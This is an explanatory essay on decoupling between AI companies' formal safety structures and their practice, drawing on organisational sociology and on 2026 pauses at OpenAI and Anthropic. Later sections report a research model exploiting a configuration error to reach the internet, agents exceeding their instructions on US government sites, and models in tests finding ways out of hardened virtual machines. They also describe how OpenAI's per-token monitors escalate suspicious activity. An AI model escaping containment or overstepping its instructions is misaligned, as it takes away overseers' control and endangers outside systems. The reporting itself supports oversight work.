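# Gaps between formal safety structures and practice at AI companies

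## Formal structures, daily practice and the idea of decoupling

AI companies have made research pledges and set up advisory councils, safety teams, review boards and nonprofit boards with the stated purpose of keeping the technology safe. But Google closed one council little more than a week after announcing it, OpenAI reportedly gave a safety team less computing power than it had promised, and several companies broke up the groups that looked for harms in their products. Some observers think the companies mainly wanted to look careful, while others attribute these outcomes to commercial pressure, bad planning or ordinary reorganisation.

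Long before AI companies existed, sociologists distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning what it announces or writes down (councils, teams, policies, pledges, charters, voting rights), from what its people do day to day. They call a lasting separation between the two "decoupling". The term describes a condition and does not by itself imply wrongdoing.

### Why organisations adopt structures they may not use

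The idea of decoupling comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that coordinating work cannot be the whole reason organisations have formal structures, because those structures often fail to do it. Most theorists of the time, following Max Weber, explained departments, rules and job titles as tools for coordinating complicated work, which spread because firms that coordinated better outcompeted the rest. Meyer and Rowan objected that researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules, many decisions were never carried out, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much.

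Their other reason is legitimacy, the acceptance of an organisation as proper by its staff, regulators, customers and the public. Law, professional training and public opinion establish shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs "myths", meaning that people take a structure for granted as the rational way to reach a goal, whatever the evidence about its effects. A firm without a safety department looks negligent to courts and to its own workers. No-smoking signs protect a firm from the charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them, and a staff of economists can reassure investors even if nobody reads the analyses. Legitimacy makes it easier to get loans, donations and willing employees, so the structure helps the organisation survive even where it does not improve the work.

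Firms in the same field also tend to develop similar structures, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) traces the standard explanation to a 1983 paper by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. In this explanation, governments and funders demand the structure, managers who are unsure what to do imitate other firms, and professionals bring the same standards to every employer.

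The structure an organization is expected to have can interfere with its work. It may cost money and produce nothing, its general rules may fit particular cases badly, or different audiences may want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and the problem with each. Managers can refuse the structure, but then they lose the support that came with it. They can follow it to the letter, but this cuts them off from outsiders they have to deal with. They can admit openly that it does not fit, which destroys the legitimacy they wanted, or promise to reform it later, which concedes that the present version is defective. Decoupling lets them avoid all four by keeping the structure while the work proceeds independently of it.

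Keeping formal structure separate from daily practice takes some effort. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look closely at it. They state goals so vaguely that no one can fail to meet them, and they avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, where administrators speak of treating patients and prefer not to know the cure rate. Staff resolve conflicts informally. People inside the organization avoid inspection because it would expose the gap between structure and practice. Trustees, accrediting agencies and government offices often go along, accepting credentials and vague goals at face value.

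In this account, decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence such ceremonies produce is "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff work behind the formal structure to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good.

The argument applies best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can inspect a car but cannot so easily discredit a high-school graduate. AI safety work looks more like schooling, because nobody can count harms that did not happen. This is a reason to expect decoupling in AI safety work, but hardly evidence of it. Meyer and Rowan argued from examples and left the testing to others. Also, not all formal policies begin as a response to outsiders. In a nationwide panel of police agencies, Desai (2026) found that agencies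 were more likely to write a formal policy on community policing the more they already practiced it, although the link was weaker where they faced competing pressures.

### Policy-practice decoupling, means-ends decoupling and recoupling

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two ways an organisation can fall short of its formal structure. In policy-practice decoupling, the organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose.

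The most careful measurement of policy-practice decoupling concerns stock repurchase programmes, or buybacks. A company's board approves a plan to buy back a certain number of the company's own shares. Investors tend to welcome the announcement, partly because executives can't spend the money on expansion or perks once it has gone to shareholders. But the plan does not oblige the company to buy any shares.

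Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 stock repurchase plans between September 1986 and December 1990. For each of the five years after a plan's adoption, they calculated the percentage of the shares available under the plan that the company bought. The average was 9% a year. For plans that the same companies had adopted earlier, the average portion left unbought was 57%.

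They then examined which companies fell furthest short of their plans. They measured the chief executive's power over the board with an index of four things: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had arrived after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their plans. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms that had announced buybacks and not completed them. Westphal and Zajac interpret this second result as executives learning from one another that announcing a buyback was enough. They call the political factors strong predictors, but the effect of the chief executive's power alone is small. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.4 percentage points less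 buying a year, compared with the average of 9.

In an earlier study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) found that investors could react favourably to executive incentive plans that the companies never put into effect. The plans also headed off more substantive reforms, which suggests that an unused structure can do harm.

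Means-ends decoupling is harder to see, because everyone is doing what the policy requires. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) describe a development charity they call TDO, whose British head office began counting "beneficiaries" to satisfy donors who wanted proof of good management. The Asia office complied. Its staff dropped advocacy and small experimental projects, whose effects are hard to count, and repeated whatever raised the total. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. "In the books it's a success story," the director for Asia told the researchers. "But for us it's a failure." An AI company could similarly run every test its safety policy requires and learn little about whether a model is dangerous.

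Bromley and Powell argue that this form has become the more common and consequential of the two, because outside scrutiny now pushes organisations to do what they say they will. They expect it to make internal structures ever more complicated, keep organisations in permanent reform, and divert resources from their main goals. Bromley and colleagues also apply the term more widely to practices, such as recycling, that work well enough but have little to do with an organisation's core business. For safety structures, the narrower sense matters more because the question is whether they make anything safer.

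In recoupling, a formal structure that was once separate from practice comes to govern it. Share buybacks are again an example. From January 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, made companies disclose each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. The rule did not require companies to buy any shares, but it let outsiders see whether they had. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked the 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004 and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, market conditions may explain part of the change.

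### A gap, a tolerated gap and a structure for show

Arguments about failed safety structures tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a gap existed, that people in charge tolerated it, and that the company created the structure for show.

Establishing a gap requires comparable records of what was promised and what happened. For a resource pledge, this means comparing the amount, what it is a fraction of and the deadline with budgets or usage logs. For a board or review body, it means comparing its written powers with the decisions people actually took. Loose wording makes the comparison hard. A company that has bought no shares a year after announcing a buyback has not broken its plan, because the plan sets no deadline. Westphal and Zajac therefore had to choose a five-year window themselves, and found that shorter ones gave much the same result. Establishing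 a means-ends gap also requires evidence about outcomes, which the organisation may never have collected.

A gap is tolerated only if someone with the power to close it knew about it and let it continue. Evidence of this can come from minutes, internal complaints, unanswered requests for resources, and testimony from the people who made those requests. A gap that managers discovered late, or tried and failed to close, does not qualify. Outsiders can also tolerate gaps. Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more stock in the hands of large institutional investors carried out less of their buyback plans, although one might expect such owners to be the most demanding. Ramoglou and colleagues go further and argue that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only in appearance. Their argument concerns auditing and accounting rules and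 expressly excludes ethical commitments.

The claim that a company created a structure for show is about what the company intended at the time, so the best evidence dates from then, such as messages about what the structure was for or proof that its founders never planned to give it money or authority. One such claim is the charge of "ethics washing", which means advertising ethical structures to gain approval without letting them change decisions. American law on share buybacks also considers intent at the time of the announcement. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that some companies buy fewer shares than they announced, but that it is illegal to deliberately announce more than they expect to buy.

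Researchers who have looked at much the same shortfall in buybacks disagree about the motive. Westphal and Zajac think executives are protecting their control over the company's cash. The finance professor David Ikenberry, in the University of Illinois' *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), said that the vast majority of programmes are well intentioned and that only a handful of companies try to mislead the market. Westphal and Zajac concede that a company may drop a buyback because of a lawsuit, a price war or an unexpected research project, but argue that such events should affect companies whether or not the chief executive dominates the board, and so cannot explain a pattern across hundreds of firms. That argument is good for a large sample, but it can't be used to identify which companies had such events, and the AI industry offers only a few episodes, compared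 with the 544 plans Westphal and Zajac studied. A claim about the motives of one AI company therefore has to rest on documents or testimony from that company.

There is also direct evidence that gaps arise without any plan to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, compared 17 multinational corporations in seven industries, matching firms that carried out their social responsibility policies with similar firms that mostly did not. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives. Where outsiders could not see what went on inside a firm, managers who decoupled did so deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things and managers disagreed about how to read the situation, separate units improvised, and the policy went unimplemented without anyone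 deciding that it should. Ratings and documents helped confirm what the firms did, but the explanation of why they did it relies heavily on the executives' own accounts, and an executive who had decoupled deliberately would have good reason to say it was unplanned. Bromley and colleagues add another possibility from their work on American nonprofits, which is that some organisations adopt a plan but lack the skills to carry it out.

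A structure adopted to satisfy outsiders can also change daily practice. TDO's head office introduced its count largely for the benefit of donors, but the count ended up determining how the Asia office was run. Evidence that a company set up a safety body to please outsiders would therefore not show that the body had no effect.

### The episodes in order of date

- 26 March to 4 April 2019: Google announces and then dissolves its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council.
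- From late 2022: internal safety reviews before release, among them those of OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.
- March and November 2023: Microsoft lays off its ethics and society team, and Meta disbands its Responsible AI team.
- July 2023 to May 2024: OpenAI pledges 20% of the compute (chips and chip-time) it has secured to date to research on controlling AI more capable than humans, and later disbands the Superalignment team set up for that research.
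- 17 to 22 November 2023: OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returns to the post.

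## The case that the structures were largely for show

Critics who accuse AI companies of ethics washing argue that the companies wanted ethics councils and safety teams mainly to win approval. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" and product plans and release cycles drive the real decisions. Jaana Parviainen, of Tampere University in Finland, describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy ethics from university labs. Parviainen also reports the suspicion that companies regulate themselves to fend off new laws.

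Set out step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. An AI company gains legitimacy from looking careful, and legislators see less need to step in.
2. Announcing a council, a team or a set of principles is cheap. Obeying one is expensive, because it can mean delaying a launch, dropping a feature or giving up revenue.
3. Companies announce these structures when staff, the press or regulators press them hardest.
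4. They then withhold the authority and resources that would let the structure change a decision. When it conflicts with a launch, the launch usually wins.
5. Managers could correct this and know how to, since they already make product teams go through privacy and security reviews.
6. Therefore the companies probably wanted the structures mainly for the approval, and cared much less about any effect on their products.

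The argument is an inference to the best explanation. Its proponents think the most likely reason for a company to keep a structure without power is that it wants approval. The premises could all be true and the conclusion false, because managers sometimes deny resources to projects they sincerely supported.

The claim about timing has some support. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, connect the growth of corporate AI ethics to the "techlash", the public turn against technology companies around 2018. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had exposed the political use of Facebook users' data, and executives had to testify before Congress. Companies responded by publishing principles, hiring social scientists and having engineers build tools to measure fairness. The same researchers' summary for policymakers, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*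 (Stanford HAI, 2023), adds that relatively few companies changed their operations much as a result. But the timing would look the same if the scandals had taught managers about harms they then wanted to prevent. The case therefore depends mostly on what companies did with the structures once they had them.

### What ethics workers told researchers

Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They also interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning and had no ethics role. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get these interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

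Hardly any of the ethics workers described open hostility. Their difficulties began with launch dates, which leaders set with investors' expectations in mind. Product managers controlled the time and money, so an ethics worker who wanted a better dataset or a few days to test a model for bias often had to persuade one to approve it. Product teams also tended to ask for advice only after they had trained the model, when any serious objection threatened the schedule. One woman who had left a large company for a nonprofit recalled that nobody opposed her suggestions and that there was just "this pressure to get this thing out".

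Metrics made things worse because companies steer their teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depend on them. Prevented harms do not appear in these numbers. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence of this, so the company carried on as before. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

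Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on knowing which engineers would listen and which managers would back them. Each reorganisation broke up some of these relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

All this left individuals to bear the risk of raising problems. An ethics worker who found a serious problem just before a launch had to report it personally, often to people with more power. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Ali and colleagues found that the pressure was especially heavy for people from marginalised backgrounds, who more often felt they had to speak up. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

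Accounts from product staff were consistent with this. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but a team is unlikely to be changing many products if product managers have never heard of it.

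Ali and colleagues are more cautious than the critics about motive. They suggest that the lack of support from leaders is "perhaps a reflection of the intended symbolic nature of the role", but they call the ethics-washing interpretation overly simplistic because ethics workers sometimes got products changed. One participant pointed out that the team would not have existed without some support from leaders. A few others worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where a committee had to approve sensitive uses of AI. Not all four researchers were outsiders, since Andrew Smart worked at Google Research.

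Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked separately at whether companies had made ethics work routine and whether that work changed their products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 US-based engineers, product managers, researchers and others who worked on AI ethics. The participants came from eight companies, five with at least 80,000 employees and three with between 300 and 3,000.

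The structures do not seem to have been for show at every company. At some, ethics review had become a normal part of releasing a product. Product teams went through several checkpoints, and specific people had to approve each stage. Participants said senior leaders read the paperwork closely enough to notice data that looked cherry-picked.

The effect on products was much weaker. A scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures had three months to work on a major product before launch, and remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Ethics teams could usually measure a problem, because measuring did not interfere with anyone's work, but they had more trouble getting it fixed. One team built a fairness measure into the system its company used for testing product changes, but this did not make anyone act on the results.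 Another wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted more conservative settings elsewhere in the system.

Ethics workers had much more influence when the law supported them. One said that a single lawyer could override executives' objections, however strong, by calling something a legal requirement. Ethics workers also gained influence during elections and public relations crises, but usually only for a while. Where there was no legal risk and fairness work would seriously hurt the product, one manager saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

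This supports the claim that managers knew how to make a safeguard binding. It is weaker evidence that they were never serious about the voluntary ones, because any firm will put its legal obligations ahead of its voluntary ones. Several ethics workers did not want the final say. The scientist who had been given three months was frustrated by the compromises but thought product managers should make the decision, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness.

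Horneber's (2025) review of the wider literature, *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reaches a similar conclusion: both policy-practice and means-ends decoupling help explain why companies carry out responsible AI so poorly. Horneber says the people who build AI can advance a new practice or act as "custodians" who hold it back. If so, some policies may fail because developers resist them, without the executives who adopted the policies having planned it.

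Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. They also found real change. Early studies often described principles that had little to do with technical teams' daily work, while studies since 2023 describe more specialised jobs, internal audits and compulsory checklists. Many practitioners now worry that companies' internal reviews are becoming box-ticking exercises. Companies may therefore be moving from policy-practice decoupling, where policies aren't carried out, to means-ends decoupling, where policies are carried out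 but do little to achieve their aims, as Bromley and Powell would expect.

The evidence is less varied than one might expect from the size of this literature. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

### A test for a symbolic ethics office

Interviews can reveal that ethics workers feel powerless, but judging a particular office requires a standard. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose one in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* They define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. They focus on behaviour because outsiders can observe it more easily than intentions, though they do not think it wrong to talk about intentions. They argue that one common way to ethics wash is to set up a merely symbolic ethics office, and that an office is merely symbolic if it has no power.

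By power they mean the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise have done. To decide whether an office has it, they borrow a theory that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971 about power between departments of the same organisation. An office must meet three conditions, each to at least some degree:

- **It copes with uncertainty that matters to the organisation.** An AI company cannot be sure how a new system will affect people or how regulators will react. An ethics office helps to manage this if it influences what the company builds and releases.
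- **The company cannot easily replace it.** Its members have expertise that other departments and available contractors lack.
- **It is central.** Its work connects with the work of other departments, and the company's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

An investigator would ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether it can refuse or demand changes, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments comply. Biddle and colleagues ask about budgets and staffing separately, because an office can have some power and still be too small for its job. A company may also follow its office's rules except when a deadline is close, or managers may use a powerful office to cover up misconduct. In all these cases the office is more than symbolic, but the company may still be ethics washing.

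An office can be symbolic even if its staff are sincere, because power in this sense depends on the office's place in the organisation. Thoughtful staff may make excellent recommendations that other departments are free to ignore. The ethics workers in the interview studies often seem to have been in this position. Their sincerity is weak evidence about the motives of the people who decided what authority they would have.

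The requirement of centrality is demanding, and a little odd for an office whose job is sometimes to slow things down, since closing it might well speed up the company's main business. Biddle and colleagues answer that pressure from outside or inside the company can make such an office indispensable. Customers might refuse to buy unchecked products, governments might penalise the company, or investors and hard-to-replace employees might threaten to leave. This complicates the argument from timing, in which critics treat the fact that a structure appeared under pressure as a sign that it was for show. If the same pressure lasts, it may give the structure its power.

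The test can also count an office as symbolic even when it does some good. Biddle and colleagues accept that a powerless office might influence researchers just by putting up posters about social responsibility, and they do not claim that every company with such an office is ethics washing. The ethics team that won more conservative settings for part of a generative AI product had no authority to insist on them. It would be safer to conclude from a failed test only that the company could ignore the office whenever it wanted to, not how often it did so.

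Applying the test to a company that builds the most capable models takes more than its written policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on releasing a model and on how much remaining risk to accept, according to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A safety advisory group makes recommendations, so on paper it has no veto. It could still have considerable power if OpenAI never released a model without the group's recommendation and leaders nearly always followed its advice, but only a record of decisions could establish that.

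Outsiders rarely have such a record. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer questions about it, and that a failure to answer is some reason to suspect ethics washing. The strength of that reason depends on the subject. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security reasons for not explaining how it protects its models. Security is a weaker excuse for not disclosing whether an ethics office has ever blocked a product.

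### From a powerless office to a company's intentions

The main objection to the ethics-washing argument is that interviews with frustrated staff can show a gap between policy and practice but not what management intended. Ethics workers know whether product teams followed their advice, but they are much less likely to know why executives created their team or decided against giving it more authority. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Ahlawat and colleagues report interviewing an executive who made those decisions. The people who agreed to talk may also have been unrepresentative, though it isn't clear in which direction. Those with the worst experiences had a reason to speak, but some may have signed agreements that prevented it.

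Both groups of researchers also concealed which companies they were describing to protect their participants. That was reasonable, but readers cannot match the accounts to a particular council or team as a result. As with the share buybacks, a general pattern can't establish what happened at one company, such as Google or OpenAI.

Critics could follow Biddle and colleagues, drop the claim about intentions, and argue that a company that advertises a powerless office misleads the public whatever its executives intended. This is a reasonable way to define the charge, but it makes the charge easier to prove by making it weaker. Executives may have hoped the office would change decisions even if it could not.

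The interviews are better evidence that managers tolerated the gap. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that people at their companies knew before release about problems with generative AI products that later dominated the news, and that fixing them had not been a priority. The instruction to do one's best regardless of the findings also suggests that somebody understood how little those findings would matter. These accounts still come from one side, but they describe things the participants saw or heard.

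A company may tolerate a gap between its safety structures and its practice without having planned it. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to describe oversight that remains formally in place while competition weakens its influence. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing. For example, a company could set up a team in good faith and sideline it when a rival launched a better product. Critics have to rule out this possibility, but Frimpong's account doesn't prove them wrong, because governance documents and public statements are no better evidence than staff interviews of what executives privately wanted.

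The interviews are also limited by their date and subject. Ali and colleagues published in 2023, and Ahlawat and colleagues finished their interviews in July of that year, the month OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Most of their participants worked on issues such as bias, harmful content and explaining models' outputs, usually in products close to release. A team that researches how to control future models depends less on product managers and more on whoever allocates staff and compute. It may face the same pressure to launch and the same difficulty in measuring harms that have not happened, but it could fail for different reasons or have more support from company leaders. The interviews suggest what to look for in a frontier safety team, such as whether it could delay a release, but they are not evidence that any such team was powerless.

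## The case for other explanations

A safety structure can fail to match practice even if nobody built it for show. The work may have moved to another part of the company. The people who set up the structure may have been sincere but designed it badly, or circumstances may have changed faster than it could adapt. The people running it may also have had real power, used it, and lost the dispute.

### Ordinary reorganisation

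Companies often reorganise, and the work of a central safety or ethics team may continue after the team disappears from the organisation chart. The main alternative to a central team is embedding, in which staff move into the product or research groups whose work they used to review. Microsoft and Meta both described changes to their responsible-AI teams in roughly these terms.

The interviews that critics rely on also provide a good argument for embedding ethics workers in product teams. Ethics workers complained that product teams consulted them too late and that they had to rely on personal contacts among the engineers. Someone on the product team goes to the planning meetings and already knows the engineers. If central teams failed because they were too far from the work, closing one could make a company's products safer.

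Safety work can also become part of how a company trains its models, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. Suspicious activity goes to slower and more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Judging the company by the number of its ethics teams would overlook this work, but the monitoring is not evidence that it grew out of any team OpenAI had closed.

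Embedding safety staff in product groups can weaken independent review even when all the work continues. A central team tests products and also gives the company a second opinion from people who do not answer to the product manager. An embedded reviewer may well report to the manager who wants to launch. A company could then truthfully say that every former member of the team still works on safety, although nobody outside the product group can object any more. To check a claim of reorganisation, an investigator would have to find out where the staff went, whether they still do the same tests, and who decides their priorities and promotions.

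### Good-faith failure

Sincere people often set up structures that do not work. They may give a council a mandate too vague to act on, promise resources before they know what else will need them, or write rules for the dangers they expect and then face different ones.

They can even fail by taking a structure too seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues use the term "institutional accidents" for what happens when policymakers expect an organisation to adopt a practice only for appearances, but its staff take it literally. Their example is the charity that ended up counting toilets, where staff did worse because they sincerely followed the policy.

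OpenAI's attempts to contain its models in the summer of 2026 are a better example of a company failing to keep up with events. Until July, it had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, such as its most advanced training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. That was a defensible way to use limited compute. After what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then rebuilt its research environment at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, one of its research models nevertheless used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according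 to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A company that wanted only the appearance of containment would probably not have accepted such delays before the second failure. But the publicity around the July attack gave the company commercial reasons to spend the money, so the spending is better evidence of serious effort than of pure motives.

Leaders can easily claim good faith after a safety structure fails, so the most useful check is what they did once they knew it was failing. The claim is credible if they investigated, funded repairs or replaced the structure with something stronger. If they had received the same complaint for a year and done nothing, they were tolerating the gap, whatever they had originally intended. The claim also becomes less credible when failures repeat, because a company whose third council fails for the same reason as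 its first can hardly say it was surprised.

### Defeat

A public fight over a safety structure is some evidence that the structure had real authority. If executives wanted a board only for the approval it brings, they would give it no power to oppose them, and most disputes would end before outsiders heard about them. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's board, which removed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned five days later.

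A charter may let directors dismiss the chief executive, but employees can threaten to resign together, investors can refuse to put in more money, and a business partner may control the chips the company needs. None of this leverage appears in the charter, and the directors may not discover how strong it is until they act. In that case, the gap between structure and practice opens only during the dispute over the dismissal.

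The winners of a dispute can then change the structure's rules or membership. Anyone who examines it a year later will find a weak body and may wrongly conclude that it was always weak. This is a good reason to prefer documents from before the dispute to descriptions of the current structure.

Critics can answer that a power that fails the first time anyone uses it was never worth much, and that founders who understood who held the money and the chips could have predicted the result. The strength of this answer depends on when the opponents gained their leverage. It works well against a company that already depended on one investor when it wrote its charter, but less well against a research laboratory that acquired large investors and paying customers years later.

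Defeat can also be gradual, with no decisive vote, as in what Frimpong calls "ethics suppression", where competition slowly weakens oversight. More than one explanation can be true at once. A badly designed board is easier to defeat, and after a team has lost an argument, its remaining staff may move into product groups, which the company can accurately call a reorganisation.

### Why the famous failures are a poor sample

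People on every side of this dispute argue from the same few episodes, which are famous because something went wrong. Suppose AI companies had set up 100 safety structures and 10 had failed. If journalists reported nine of the failures and five of the 90 successes, the public would know of 14 cases, and nearly two-thirds of them would be failures, even though the true failure rate was 10%.

Successes tend to get little publicity. If a review delays a launch by two weeks while engineers fix a fault, there is little to report, and the company doesn't want to advertise the fault. But some failures also get little publicity. A team that keeps its name but never gets a proper budget may go unnoticed for years, especially if its members have signed non-disclosure agreements. The famous cases probably include too many dramatic collapses, which make defeat look common, and too few cases of slow neglect,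 the main subject of the argument that safety structures are for show. It isn't clear which way the famous cases are biased overall.

Looking only at failures also makes their causes hard to identify. Even if every council that failed had been founded during a scandal, the scandals might not explain the failures, because the councils that survived might have been founded during scandals too. Crilly and colleagues dealt with this by including both successes and failures, as did Westphal and Zajac in their work on share buybacks.

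A comparable study of AI companies could start from their written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share. Under these conditions, companies say they will stop developing a model if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. A researcher could in principle find every occasion when a company's condition for halting was met and count how often the company stopped, but most of the necessary records are inside the companies.

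The famous cases are still useful. A well-documented one can show how a particular structure failed and refute the claim that such structures always work, but it can't show how often they fail.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Safety structures at AI companies are not always for show. In 2026, these structures led OpenAI and Anthropic to give up training time that both companies badly wanted.

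The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold for a dangerous capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks, and it began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. That summer, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI described these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

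The written policy may not have been decisive here, although it appears to have governed practice. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as well as the evidence about Astra, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. In the August announcement, OpenAI did not mention any recommendation from its safety advisory group, whose advice is not binding. OpenAI's leaders might have paused even without a framework.

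The next halt was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September because the research model had reached the internet. Reuters reported on 24 October that training had resumed. The public learned of the halt on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, presented the decision to halt as following that disclosure. If OpenAI's starting date is right, the halt had begun five days earlier. That makes it harder to explain as a reaction to bad press, although the company may have expected some.

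Three days after announcing the halt, OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By contrast, ethics workers in the earlier interview studies often described finding a problem shortly before a launch and watching the launch go ahead.

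OpenAI had several reasons to want to look careful. Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI announced the delayed release the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Not all the pressure was to slow down, since Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Even if OpenAI wanted approval, that would not make the halt symbolic, because the company still lost the training time.

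Some of the changes also outlasted the halt. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described offline training environments and reported that the company had used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, which are meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. A company interested only in reassurance would have had little reason to publish those findings. The written rules still lagged behind practice. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treated full safety cases, meaning comprehensive, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star".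 By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic's delay came without an incident. In August the company had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months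 apart. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on that post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

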